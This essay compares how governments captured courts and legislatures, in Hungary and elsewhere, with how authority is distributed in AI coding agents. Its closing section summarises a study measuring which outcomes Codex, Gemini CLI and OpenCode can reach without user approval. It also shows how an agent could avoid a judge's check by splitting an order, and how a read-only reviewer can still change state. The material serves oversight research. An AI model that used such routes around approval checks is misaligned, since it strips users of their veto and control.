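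It probably lost little by making this concession. Court presidents could still depart from the yearly scheme for allocating cases if a judge was ill or overloaded, or if judges moved between courts. The presidents owed their posts, and often bonuses, to the head of the Judicial Office. Few cases were politically important, and most of those arose in the capital. Prosecutors could also keep some from reaching a judge. Vincze says only that critics allege that sensitive cases were steered. This would be hard to prove, because each departure from the scheme has an ordinary administrative reason.

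*Managing courts in competitive authoritarian regimes* (Hanelt and Vincze, 2025) provides the best evidence on how judges experienced the system. Hanelt and Vincze interviewed ten current and former judges and five outside experts, and used only information that at least two interviews supported. They acknowledge that their sample may lean towards critics of the government. They found that officials mostly avoided interfering in individual judgments but often used administrative powers to punish awkward judges. Most judges followed their incentives. The law also banned judges from political activity, which made open resistance risky.

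### A parliament that passed everything

Fidesz already controlled the legislature, but it still had to deal with debate, consultation and the opposition. Between May 2010 and the end of 2012, parliament, which Lundgren and Fischerová call a "legislative factory", adopted 589 laws and amendments, as many as in the previous four-year term.

Ministries had to consult the public on their bills, but individual MPs did not, so Fidesz MPs introduced many of the most important bills, including the constitution. By the middle of the term, parliament had passed 199 of the 260 bills from individual government MPs and one of the 354 from the opposition. In late 2011 parliament also rewrote its rules of procedure, lowering the threshold for using an exceptional urgent procedure from four-fifths of the MPs present to two-thirds. Under this procedure, MPs could have three hours to propose amendments before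 a vote the next day.

The government's own MPs could have stopped almost any of this. If five of the 262 had refused to vote for an amendment, it would have failed. But they belonged to a highly disciplined party whose leader decided their career prospects.

Fidesz lost its two-thirds majority in 2015 and regained it in 2018. From 2020, the government ruled by emergency decree much of the time. *A hollowed out National Assembly, a year on* (2023), by the Hungarian news site Telex, describes how the opposition could still speak in parliament but committees often blocked its motions before they were debated. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human-rights group, found that consultation remained mostly a formality even after the 2022 reforms that the EU had set as conditions for funding. Fidesz stayed in power until the 2026 election.

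### Poland, without the votes to amend

Poland's Law and Justice party won a parliamentary majority in October 2015 but fell far short of the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution. It still captured the Constitutional Tribunal, largely by declining to carry out formalities the Tribunal depended on.

The outgoing parliament had given the new government an opening by choosing five Tribunal judges shortly before the election, two of them for seats that were not yet vacant. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the new government, refused to swear in any of the five. The new parliament elected five of its own in December, and Duda swore those in. The Tribunal ruled that three of the original five were entitled to their seats, but Duda still did not swear them in. In March 2016 the Tribunal struck down a law that would have slowed its work, and the government refused to publish the judgment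 in the official gazette. When the Tribunal president's term ended that December, Duda appointed a successor who let the three judges elected to the disputed seats by the new parliament sit.

The Tribunal had kept every power the constitution gave it, but it relied on the president to swear in its judges and on officials to print its judgments. The constitution's drafters had assumed both would do so.

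The government did most of the rest through ordinary laws. In 2017, new laws let the justice minister replace court presidents freely for six months and gave parliament, instead of judges, the power to choose most members of the council that nominates new judges. Duda vetoed two of three judicial bills after large protests that July, then signed revised versions in December. In 2018 the government copied Hungary by cutting the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65. This time the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the change while the case was pending, and the judges were back at work within months.

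The captured Tribunal could also give the government some of what a constitutional majority would have given it. In October 2020 it ruled that abortion for fetal abnormalities, the ground for nearly all legal abortions in Poland, was unconstitutional. Parliament had backed away from a near-total ban in 2016 after mass protests.

### Turkey, by referendum

Turkey's governing AKP had better reasons than Fidesz to distrust the courts. In 2008 the Constitutional Court came within one vote of closing the party, and the judiciary had long protected a secular and military establishment that few democrats would defend. In September 2010, 58% of voters approved constitutional amendments that enlarged the Constitutional Court to 17 members. The amendments also expanded the council that appoints and disciplines judges from 7 full members to 22, ten of them elected by judges and prosecutors. The European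 Commission welcomed the package, which also let individuals take rights complaints to the Constitutional Court.

This was not clearly capture yet. Enlarging a judicial council can make it represent the judiciary better, but it also creates many vacancies at once, and candidates backed by the justice ministry won the judges' vote. After corruption investigations reached ministers' families in December 2013, parliament passed a law giving the justice minister more control of the council's staff and business. The Constitutional Court annulled much of the law in April 2014. The ruling was not retroactive, so officials the minister had already replaced did not get their jobs back, much as Hungary's senior judges had lost their posts before winning their case.

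After Turkey's failed military coup of July 2016, the authorities suspended about 2,700 judges within a day. In April 2017, under a state of emergency, 51% of voters approved a new presidential system. It cut the judicial council to 13 members. The president appoints four, parliament appoints seven, and the other two are the justice minister and a ministry official. Judges no longer elect any members. No one could have predicted this result from the text of the 2010 amendments, but both the 2010 and 2017 referendums changed the judiciary as part of a long list of amendments that voters had to accept or reject as a whole.

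### Venezuela, where the court replaced the legislature

In May 2004 Hugo Chávez's slim majority in Venezuela's National Assembly enlarged the Supreme Tribunal from 20 justices to 32 and allowed the Assembly to elect justices by a simple majority. That December it named 17 justices to fill the new seats and some vacancies. Because Chávez's movement also controlled the legislature for the next eleven years, the loyal tribunal rarely had to take dramatic action.

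Then, in December 2015, the opposition won 112 of the Assembly's 167 seats, exactly enough for a two-thirds majority. Before leaving office, the old Assembly appointed another 13 justices. A week later, citing alleged vote-buying, the Tribunal suspended the election of the deputies from the state of Amazonas, three of whom were from the opposition. The opposition seated those deputies anyway, and the Tribunal declared the whole Assembly in contempt and its acts void.

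In October 2016 the Tribunal let Nicolás Maduro, Chávez's successor, approve the national budget without the Assembly. On 29 March 2017 it announced it would exercise the Assembly's powers itself. The attorney general, until then a government loyalist, condemned this as a break in the constitutional order, and the Tribunal withdrew part of the ruling within days. By August a new constituent assembly, elected in a vote the opposition boycotted, had taken over lawmaking.

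Hungary's government used a captured court mostly to let its own laws through, while Venezuela's Tribunal disabled another check, the legislature. An observer who looked only at the Tribunal's disputes with the legislature before 2015 would have seen little cause for concern, because the same movement controlled both.

### Six things worth controlling

The four governments had different ideologies and different legal tools, but they went after much the same powers.

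| Power | How a government gained it | What it could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Hungary tied places on the nominating committee to party size | Fill vacancies without the opposition |
| Who may hear what | Hungary took most tax and budget laws away from its Constitutional Court | Act freely in an area where it had just lost |
| How long judges serve | Hungary cut the retirement age and gave new officials terms of nine or twelve years | Empty senior posts, then keep its own choices in place |
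| Who assigns cases | Hungarian court presidents kept wide exceptions to the allocation scheme | Send a sensitive case to a reliable judge |
| Who pays | Hungary's Judicial Office gave court presidents bonuses; Venezuela's government cut off the Assembly's funds | Reward cooperation or starve an opponent |
| Who can change the rules | Hungary used its two-thirds majority; Turkey used referendums | Obtain any of the other five powers |

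A government does not need all six, because some can substitute for others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a court has twenty judges and the government can rely on two. If a lottery assigns the cases, a sensitive case reaches a reliable judge 10% of the time. Raising that to 90% would mean replacing sixteen judges, which people would notice. If a friendly court president assigns the cases, two reliable judges are enough, because the president can send them all the sensitive ones. The other eighteen can remain independent, and anyone surveying the court's ordinary work would correctly conclude that they are.

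The power to change the rules is the most valuable because whoever holds it can use it to gain all the others. Poland's government lacked this power, so it needed a cooperative president, officials who would not publish a judgment, and more time.

The Hungarian case also suggests a sequence in how governments treat courts. Parliament narrowed the Constitutional Court's powers while the Court was hostile. Once the government had filled the Court with its own choices, it had reason to widen those powers again, and Hanelt and Vincze describe how the right to hear complaints against individual judgments turned the Court into a means of correcting other courts. A government that gives a court more power may therefore be strengthening a check or rewarding a court it has already captured, and the text of the law looks the same in both cases.

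### Harmless parts, harmful combinations

Scheppele calls the result a *Frankenstate*, a form of rule that combines reasonable pieces of democracies in ways that concentrate power. The name refers to Frankenstein's monster, which was built from parts of normal bodies. In Stanford Legal's *How Democracies Collapse from Within* (2026), a podcast interview, Scheppele applies the idea to judges' retirement age. Many American states set one without harm. But in a career judiciary where the oldest judges run the courts, suddenly lowering that age removes the leaders all at once, and whoever controls appointments can replace them.

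Hungary's election law shows the mechanism more exactly. Germany has long tolerated electoral districts of quite unequal size. Scheppele explains that this matters little there because seats from the party lists bring each party's total back into line with its share of the vote. Hungary borrowed the tolerance for unequal districts but weakened the correction from its own party lists. Votes for losing candidates had always counted again towards the list seats, to compensate parties that did badly in the districts. Under the law of December 2011, a winner's surplus votes counted again too. If a Fidesz candidate beat a Socialist by 20,000 votes to 15,000, the Socialists still carried 15,000 votes over to the lists, but Fidesz now carried over nearly 5,000. In 2014 Fidesz won 45% of the list vote, down from 53%, and took 133 of 199 seats, the minimum for a two-thirds majority.

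Another combination of rules allowed a few officials to bring down a newly elected government, as Scheppele pointed out in 2013. A Budget Council full of Fidesz appointees could veto any budget that added to the national debt. Separately, the constitution allowed the president, also from Fidesz, to dissolve parliament if it had no budget by 31 March. Each rule was ordinary on its own, since many countries have a fiscal council and a budget deadline is good practice.

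A checklist misses this because it assesses one institution at a time. Hungary held contested elections and had a constitutional court, an ombudsman and an audit office, most of them with longer terms and higher voting thresholds than before. Each of these normally counts in a country's favour. But requiring a two-thirds vote to fill an office protects its independence only if no single party holds two-thirds of the seats. When one does, it can choose the official alone, and the threshold prevents its successors from removing them. Ratings reflected some of the damage. Freedom House, an American group that scores countries on political rights, sharply lowered Hungary's rating for press freedom in 2011, but early in 2013 it still classed the country as "Free".

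Some of Hungary's changes were objectionable even on their own. The government limited a court's powers weeks after losing a case there, and an eligibility rule excluded one sitting judge. Lundgren and Fischerová judged many of the changes serious enough to deserve separate scrutiny, but they were struck most by the "sheer accumulation of reforms". They recommended that the Council of Europe's assembly place Hungary under formal monitoring. In June 2013 the assembly voted not to, even though it could see all the changes together.

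Critics may also see a power grab where there is none. Almost any set of laws looks sinister to someone who dislikes the government, and a critic can always say that the laws are harmful in combination. The charge becomes testable if the critic names a specific action that the incumbent can now take and shows that nobody outside the incumbent's control can block it. The budget veto and the retirement of senior judges both pass that test.

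### Cases chosen for how they ended

Scholars study Hungary, Poland, Turkey and Venezuela because capture succeeded there, at least for some years. These cases therefore show how capture can be done, but little about how often attempts succeed. Many governments have changed a retirement age or added judges to a court without capturing it, and few people write about them. In Hungary itself, a coalition of Socialists and Liberals held two-thirds of the seats from 1994 to 1998, with the same power to amend the constitution, and did not take over the Constitutional Court. Perhaps the two parties restrained each other, but one example is not enough to tell.

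The histories also cannot separate the effects of causes that occurred together. In the same year, Hungary had a deep recession, a collapsed party system, an easily amended constitution and an election law that magnified the winner's lead. Hanelt and Vincze add that Hungary's government had to look acceptable to the EU, so governments under less scrutiny may not rely on informal control in the same way.

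The effect of even a single step is hard to assess. In March 2013, judges elected by the governing coalition were due to hold eight of the Constitutional Court's fifteen seats. Without the four seats added in 2011, the same vacancies would have given them only four of eleven, so the enlargement seems to have given them a majority sooner, perhaps by a year or two. But by then parliament was adding the laws that the Court had annulled to the constitution, and it might have done so just as easily if the old judges had still held the majority.

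## Where checks held or were rebuilt, and what comparisons across countries show

In 2009 Colombia's Congress called a referendum on letting President Álvaro Uribe run for a third term. Around 70% of Colombians approved of him, and he would probably have won both the referendum and the election. On 26 February 2010 the Constitutional Court struck the referendum down by seven votes to two. Uribe accepted the ruling, and his former defence minister won the presidency that year.

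In 2005 the Court had upheld an amendment allowing presidents two terms in a row instead of one, on the grounds that a single re-election left the constitution's basic design intact. This reasoning implied a limit on further re-elections. When the proposal for a third term came up, the judges objected to the procedure because the referendum campaign had overspent and Congress had altered the question that citizens had signed. They also considered how twelve years in office would affect appointments. Colombia staggers the terms of the officials who watch the president, so a president who serves four years influences the choice of only some of them, while one who serves twelve would influence the choice of almost all.

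Uribe had little influence over the judges. Colombian presidents draw up the shortlists for only three of the Court's nine seats, and judges serve a single eight-year term. The Court also claimed the power to annul amendments that in effect replace the constitution, a power Hungary's court had declined to use. It also helped that the election was three months away and several of Uribe's allies wanted to succeed him.

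### Israel's one-vote majority

Israel has a set of "basic laws" instead of a single written constitution, and its parliament, the Knesset, can pass most of them by a simple majority. In January 2023 the justice minister proposed giving the governing coalition control of the committee that selects judges and letting 61 of the Knesset's 120 members override court rulings. Large weekly protests followed, and thousands of military reservists threatened to stop reporting for duty. In March Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced that he was dismissing the defence minister, who had called for a pause. A general strike grounded flights the next day, and Netanyahu suspended the bills.

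The coalition then tried a smaller step, an amendment that stopped courts from annulling government decisions as unreasonable. It passed in July by 64 votes to 0, with the opposition boycotting. The Supreme Court struck it down on 1 January 2024, by eight votes to seven. Two of the eight had already retired and could vote only because Israeli law gives departing judges three months to finish their cases.

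If the coalition had gained control of appointments in early 2023, it might have needed to place only one judge to reverse that result. The protests therefore probably mattered as much as the ruling, because they protected the Court's membership until it could rule. In March 2025 the Knesset passed a revised law that gives politicians more influence over the selection committee, starting with the following Knesset.

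### Brazil's courts under and after Bolsonaro

Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's president from 2019 to 2022, appointed only two of the eleven Supreme Court justices and never had enough votes in Congress to amend the constitution. When he asked for printed ballots in 2021, claiming the voting machines were open to fraud, the lower house gave him 229 of the 308 votes he needed. The electoral court certified his defeat in 2022 and rejected his party's challenge. It later barred him from office until 2030, and in September 2025 a Supreme Court panel sentenced him to 27 years in prison for plotting a coup.

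V-Dem, a research project whose experts rate every country's democracy each year, gives much of the credit to the independent electoral authority and to citizens' groups that countered disinformation. But the Supreme Court also took on jobs that role separation is meant to keep apart. In 2019 its president, without a request from prosecutors, opened an inquiry into threats and false news aimed at the Court and chose Justice Alexandre de Moraes to run it. Moraes came to oversee investigations into people who had threatened him, and later sat on the panel that convicted Bolsonaro.

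Defenders of the inquiry reply that Bolsonaro's chief prosecutor rarely acted against him, so nobody else would have investigated. That may be right, and the full Court approved the inquiry by ten votes to one. Still, a court gains power when it can open, investigate and decide the same case, and it may keep that power after the emergency.

### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, tried to take power all at once. At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024 he declared martial law, and his military command banned all political activity, including the legislature's. Troops and police surrounded the National Assembly, and some members climbed the fence to get in. Of the 300 members, 190 reached the chamber, and at about 1 a.m. all of them, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it at around 4:30 a.m.

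South Korea's constitution obliges the president to lift martial law when a majority of all National Assembly members demands it, so the Assembly needed nobody else's agreement. The opposition had won a majority that April and had strong reasons to use this power. Everyone could also see the breach on live television before Yoon had gained anything from it. Hungary's opposition lacked the votes and never had a single breach that was as obvious to the public. V-Dem finds that, in general, legislatures can do very little to halt a decline once it has started.

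Removing Yoon took four more months. The first impeachment vote failed because his party boycotted it, and the second passed on 14 December. The Constitutional Court had to confirm the impeachment, but three of its nine seats were vacant. Removal takes six votes, so a single dissent among the six sitting judges would have put Yoon back in office. The acting president declined to appoint the judges the Assembly had chosen, much as Poland's president had refused to swear in judges in 2015. The Assembly impeached him as well, and his replacement appointed two of the three. In April 2025 the eight judges voted unanimously to remove Yoon.

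An agent pipeline's judge should likewise be most effective against a sudden seizure of power. For example, the purchasing company's judge would easily catch an order for a million pumps.

### Hungary after April 2026

In April 2026 Fidesz lost an election under rules it had written to favour the winner. Péter Magyar's new Tisza party won 53% of the vote and 71% of the seats. Sadurski (2026) notes in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* that this closely mirrors the 2022 election, when Fidesz won 68% of the seats with 54% of the vote. Magyar therefore had the same power to amend the constitution that Viktor Orbán had gained in 2010.

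Tisza used it quickly. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office in total, including past service, which rules out Orbán and will eventually rule out Magyar. On 13 July it passed the 17th amendment by 139 votes to six while Fidesz boycotted the session (bne IntelliNews, *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok*, 2026). OSW (2026), a Polish government-funded research centre, calls the amendment the most comprehensive change to the system since the constitution of 2011.

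The amendment ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz-era parliament had elected in 2024. It also restored a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges. According to the law firm CMS's *Hungary's parliament passes amendment of the constitution* (2026), the age limit removed four of the Court's fifteen judges on 1 September, including the Court's president. Parliament had already elected one new judge in July by 138 votes to six, according to ta3's *Maďarsko má nového ústavného sudcu. Nominanta Tiszy zvolili poslanci, Fidesz hlasovanie bojkotoval* (2026). It elected five more on 15 September, all of them Tisza's candidates, according to ma.hu's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjait* (2026).

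Some of these changes help the present government, while others mainly help whoever comes next.

| Change | Effect on the Tisza government | Effect on a later government |
|---|---|---|
| End the president's term | Removes an opponent who could delay laws or send them to the Court | Inherits a precedent for dismissing officials early |
| Retire constitutional judges at 70 | Opens seats that Tisza can fill alone | Faces judges whom Tisza chose, for nine years instead of twelve |
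| Let the Court review tax and budget laws again | Adds a limit, if the new judges use it | Adds the same limit |
| Require a two-thirds vote for fewer laws | Changes little, since Tisza has two-thirds | Can reverse Tisza's policies with a simple majority |
| End the Budget Council's veto | Removes the threat of a blocked budget | Removes the same threat |

Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*, describes a paradox in which the government is restoring the rule of law through the kind of rapid constitutional changes for which Fidesz was criticised for years. A new twelve-year limit on service in parliament will stop 22 of Fidesz's 52 MPs from running again. HRT's *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda* (2026) reported the same complaint about speed when the new Constitutional Court judge was elected in July through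 a fast-tracked process. Before the vote on the amendment, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Draft 17th Amendment to the Fundamental Law* (2026) supported restoring the rule of law but argued that legislative procedure had to be followed in full because senior officials were being removed. It called for a longer public consultation, partly so that the officials responsible for damaging the rule of law could not raise procedural objections.

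*Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary* (Gultasli, 2026), an interview with Scheppele, contains the fullest defence. Scheppele argues that Fidesz had blocked the lawful ways to remove the president and the Constitutional Court's judges. A change to the law on the presidency the year before had removed parliament's one way to impeach the president, any other attempt at removal had to go through the packed Court, and only the Court's own judges could dismiss a colleague. Following these rules would have let the old government keep blocking the new one. Scheppele thinks Hungary may break its national law where that brings it back into line with European law, which also binds the country and limits what the new government may do.

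But European law is a weak limit in the short run. Sulyok asked the Venice Commission about his removal in June. The Commission first treated the request as urgent, then postponed it to October, and now plans to adopt its opinion on 11–12 December, according to Sereg (2026) in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*. By then the president will have been out of office for months and the new judges will be sitting. The Commission can only advise, and Scheppele criticises it for insisting that every step to undo state capture be lawful under national law.

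The constitutional lawyer Nóra Chronowski made a narrower argument in Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026). Sulyok had signed earlier amendments without comment, including one that let a minister suspend a dual national's citizenship with no legal remedy, and objected only when his own job was at risk. She concluded that his swift removal was "exceptionally" acceptable. Two months later parliament elected her to the Constitutional Court. Her argument may still be sound, but she had publicly defended the amendment that opened most of the Court's new seats.

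The amendment creates an office to recover stolen public assets, with its own powers of prosecution. Tisza's opponents and sympathisers both see a danger in how little legal protection people have against it. Ancsy (2026) reported in *A Fidesz-frakció a Velencei Bizottság delegációjával találkozott Budapesten* that Fidesz complained to the Venice Commission in October about people having too few legal remedies against the office. Scheppele had raised a similar worry about the draft, which lacked judicial review.

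Scheppele also wants a proportional election law, so that no party can again turn about half the vote into two-thirds of the seats. Such a law would be better evidence of good faith than the term limits, because it would remove the power that made all the other changes possible. Until parliament passes it, nobody outside Tisza can stop the next amendment. The government has promised a new constitution after wide public consultation, and has asked the Venice Commission for advice on that too.

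### Poland without a constitutional majority

The coalition that defeated Poland's Law and Justice party in 2023 could not amend the constitution or override a presidential veto. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) describes how President Duda used his veto and the captured Constitutional Tribunal to resist two bills to overhaul the Tribunal. The coalition hoped to win the presidency in 2025, but the candidate Law and Justice supported won.

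The government has therefore kept the Tribunal's rulings from taking effect by not publishing them. Law and Justice did the same in 2016, when the Tribunal was still independent. Scheppele defends the tactic as a way to keep a captured court from blocking recovery, but concedes that it is neither elegant nor legal.

The ordinary courts are harder to repair. About 3,500 judges got their posts through the appointment process that Law and Justice had introduced. Adam Bodnar, the justice minister, proposed that those who had come up through normal judicial training would stay, existing judges would lose only their promotions, and outsiders brought into senior posts would lose their jobs. The Venice Commission objected to the dismissals and to Bodnar's idea of dissolving the Tribunal and starting again.

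Poland's government has moved more slowly than Hungary's and removed fewer of the people who block it. But it also lacks the supermajority that would let Magyar consolidate power if he turned out to be another Orbán. In general, according to Bianchi and colleagues, following due process leaves the old regime's appointees in place for years, while breaking the rules weakens respect for the rules and may make future backsliding easier.

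### How often democracies survive a decline

Counting every recorded decline avoids selecting cases by how they ended. *Deterring Dictatorship* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2020) uses V-Dem's ratings to identify 96 periods between 1900 and 2019 in which a democracy became substantially less democratic. Only 19 ended without a breakdown, meaning that the country remained classified as a democracy throughout. The journal version, *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021), concludes that about one in five democracies avoids breakdown once a decline begins.

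The study treats resilience as two stages, avoiding a decline and surviving one, because a safeguard can work at one stage and seem useless at the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a decline begins in 10 of 100 democracies with strong courts and in 40 of 100 with weak ones, and that 60% of the declines in each group end in breakdown. Then 6 democracies with strong courts break down and 24 with weak ones, but a comparison of only the countries already in decline would suggest that courts make no difference. The few leaders who take on a strong court may also be unusually powerful. Boese and colleagues therefore used a selection model, which estimates both stages together and tries to correct for unmeasured differences between the countries that enter a decline and those that do not.

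Researchers found that richer democracies and those with stronger constraints on the executive were less likely to start declining. Once a decline had begun, democracies were less likely to break down if they had durable judicial constraints, a long democratic history and democratic neighbours.

V-Dem's 2025 policy brief reports a similar figure for recent decades. Of the 49 declines since 1994 with a known outcome, 41 ended in breakdown. But the brief counts only nine escapes since 1900, while the earlier paper counted 19 over a slightly shorter period. Both counts come from the same project, so the number evidently depends a lot on how researchers classify borderline cases.

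### How long recoveries last

Many democracies return after breaking down. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) defines a turnaround as a decline in democracy closely followed by a linked recovery. V-Dem calls it a U-turn when the recovery brings a country back to roughly its earlier level of democracy. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele, 2026) cites a later version of this research covering 102 attempted U-turns from 1900 to 2023, nearly 70% of which ended in democracy. Of these attempts, 45 began in democracies. Democracy broke down completely in 39 of the 45 and later returned in 33 of those 39.

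The 102 cases include only countries where a recovery had started, so those odds don't apply to a democracy that has just broken down. V-Dem finds that 46% of all declines in democracies since 1900 ended in a U-turn. It also finds that no democracy, except possibly Bolivia, has regained its old level after more than ten years of decline, which bears on Hungary after sixteen years of Fidesz.

Bianchi and colleagues call a recovery enduring if the country's score on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, falls by no more than 0.05 in the following five years. By their figures, about 82% of recoveries before 1994 endured, compared with about 10% since. The two recent recoveries that endured were in Mali and Malawi, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year. The researchers blame the failures on loyalists left in office, new leaders who enjoy the powers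 they inherit, and weaker international support for democracy.

The contrast is large, but the exact percentages are questionable. Bianchi and colleagues list 21 recoveries since 1994, five of which were too recent to judge, so two successes would be 12.5% of the rest. No whole number of the 19 earlier recoveries comes to 82%. A fall of 0.05 is also fairly small, and some decline is to be expected after a recovery, since a recovery is defined as ending when the score stops rising. Scheppele calls the relapses further "autocratic" episodes, which is a stronger claim than the study's measurements support.

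### Do the ratings exaggerate the decline?

All these counts rest on experts' judgements. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng asked whether experts had become more pessimistic while democracy itself had changed little. They looked at facts that need little interpretation, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists governments jail. On average, these measures showed little or no global decline in democracy over the previous decade. Little and Meng suggested that heavy news coverage of backsliding could have made experts stricter, but they did not claim to have proved it.

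Researchers at V-Dem, led by Carl Henrik Knutsen, replied that the objective measures leave out much of backsliding, and that their own tests found little sign that experts had grown harsher over time. Michael Miller argued that the objective index works especially badly within democracies, where the early damage is subtle. In Hungary, for example, a new rule about who assigns cases to judges would not show up in any count of elections or term limits. But Hungary also gives Little and Meng some support, because V-Dem had classed it as an autocracy for years before its government lost an election and left office.

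Counts of democracies are also less alarming. Brownlee and Miao, in *Why Democracies Survive*, note that Freedom House counted 116 electoral democracies at the start of the 2010s and 115 at the end, though several countries joined or left the list in between. Levitsky and Way (2023), in *Democracy's Surprising Resilience*, argue that most countries that became democratic between 1975 and 2000 have stayed so because of economic development and because authoritarian rule is hard to sustain. This is compatible with the findings of Boese and colleagues, since most democracies can be holding up even if those that begin to decline usually fail.

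### What the comparisons say about one safeguard

Courts have the best statistical support of any single safeguard. Douglas Gibler and Kirk Randazzo (2011) studied 163 countries from 1960 to 2000 and found that established independent courts were associated with a lower risk of sliding towards authoritarian rule, while newly created courts were associated with a higher risk of collapse. Countries often create courts during upheavals, so the new courts may not have caused the higher risk, but the finding suggests that founding a court gives little protection by itself.

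James Melton and Tom Ginsburg (2014) compared six constitutional protections for judges, including secure pay and long tenure, with ratings of how independently the judges behaved. Only the rules on selecting and removing judges seemed to matter in practice, and they worked together. This makes sense in light of the cases, because a president limited by only one of these rules can still change who sits on a court, either by waiting to choose judges' successors or by removing judges who rule the wrong way.

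Such studies cannot show that adding one of these rules to a given country would save its democracy. Independent courts tend to occur alongside wealth, competitive parties and a free press, and too few countries escaped to separate the effects of each. Sorting the 19 escapes by whether the country had strong courts, a long democratic history and democratic neighbours would give eight groups averaging just over two countries each. Ratings of court independence also partly measure the outcome they are used to explain. Experts call a court independent partly because the government obeys it, and a government that obeys its courts is already less likely to be dismantling democracy.

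## Measuring who can act alone in today's coding agents

Researchers who compare countries have to rely on experts' ratings because they can't rerun a presidency to test which courts would have stopped it. AI agents are easier to examine because a researcher can install the version that customers use, fix its settings, and test which actions go through and whose approval each one needs. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) does this for OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode, three coding agents that write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. Each agent offers several modes. Some ask the user before a risky step, some ask a second AI model, and some rarely ask anyone. The study covers 13 of these configurations.

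### Counting who has to take part

Chen and colleagues start from outcomes instead of permissions. An outcome, such as deleting a protected file, counts only if it happens. To delete a file, the agent must remove that file and leave neighbouring files intact. To deploy a program, it must change the running version, not just the stored code. Permissions are a poorer guide because a system may forbid one route to a result while leaving another open.

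For each outcome, the researchers look for the smallest groups of participants that can bring it about, meaning groups that could no longer do so if they lost any one member. Participants can be people or AI models, while fixed software rules count as part of the system. In the purchasing pipeline, buying a single machine for $8,000 requires the planner, the judge and the executor. Buying twelve pumps for $8,400 requires only the planner and the executor, because they can avoid the judge's check by splitting the order.

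Three measures follow from these groups. *System Authority* is the share of listed outcomes that the system can reach at all. If the list has *N* outcomes and the system can reach *R* of them:

System Authority = *R* / *N*

*Authority Separation* is the average number of participants who must act together. Let *m* be the size of the smallest group that can bring about a given outcome. Adding over the reachable outcomes:

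Authority Separation = (sum of *m*) / *R*

*Principal Authority* describes a single participant, which computer-security researchers call a principal. Let *d* be the size of the smallest qualifying group that includes this participant. It scores 1/*d* for that outcome, which is 1 if it can act alone and 1/2 if it needs one partner. It scores 0 if it belongs to no qualifying group. Adding over the whole list:

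Principal Authority = (sum of 1/*d*) / *N*

The score reflects a participant's best opportunity, not its average one. An assistant that can delete a file alone has that power even if it sometimes asks a reviewer first. Chen and colleagues prove that 1/*d* is the only rule that meets three conditions: a participant with no opportunity scores zero, one whose only groups have *k* members scores 1/*k*, and adding opportunities that need at least as many participants as its best one doesn't change its score. The third condition makes the score depend only on the best opportunity, so anyone who wanted to measure typical behaviour would reject it.

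### Codex with and without approval

Codex normally runs inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks that its commands can reach. In the mode that asks the user before going further, it can reach 597 of the 599 outcomes on the researchers' list. The main assistant can bring about 318 of these alone, and the other 279 also need the user. The average number of participants required is therefore:

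(318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 = 876 / 597 = 1.467

The assistant scores 1 for each of the 318 outcomes and 1/2 for each of the 279:

(318 + 139.5) / 599 = 0.764

The user can approve requests but scores nothing for acting alone, which leaves 139.5 / 599, or 0.233.

Full Access mode adds only two outcomes, changing a password and activating a group membership in an existing session, but it lets the assistant bring about all 599 outcomes alone. System Authority rises only from 0.997 to 1.000, while the average number of participants falls from 1.467 to 1 and the assistant's own score rises from 0.764 to 1. An auditor who only listed what Codex can do would find the two new outcomes but miss that the user had lost a veto over 279 others.

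A third mode sends the same 279 outcomes to a second AI model instead of the user. OpenAI's documentation for this mode, *Auto-review*, calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", which is consistent with the first two measures staying the same. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI uses a separate reviewer because the main agent is optimised to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle.

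The swap does change who holds authority. The user's authority falls from 0.233 to zero, and the reviewer gets 0.457, which is more than the user had because the reviewer can also act. The reviewer shares in the 279 reviewed outcomes and can bring about another 134 alone, all of which the assistant could already bring about alone. Most of the 134 only involve reading. But 27 of them change the state of a terminal, a database connection or something similar, even though OpenAI configures the reviewer as read-only, because that setting only restricts what the reviewer can do to files.

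### Two planning modes and an extra reviewer

The other two products show how little the name of a mode reveals.

| Configuration | Outcomes reached | Average participants required | Main assistant's authority | User's authority | Model reviewer's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, user approves | 597 | 1.467 | 0.764 | 0.233 | none |
| Codex, model approves | 597 | 1.467 | 0.764 | none | 0.457 |
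| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 | none | none |
| OpenCode, building | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 | 0.000 | none |
| OpenCode, planning | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 | 0.000 | none |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 1.857 | 0.527 | 0.395 | none |
| Gemini CLI, default with reviewer | 552 | 2.837 | 0.338 | 0.263 | 0.320 |
| Gemini CLI, fewest prompts | 552 | 1.013 | 0.916 | 0.006 | none |
| Gemini CLI, fewest prompts with reviewer | 552 | 1.993 | 0.468 | 0.004 | 0.450 |
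| Gemini CLI, planning | 76 | 1.092 | 0.121 | 0.006 | none |

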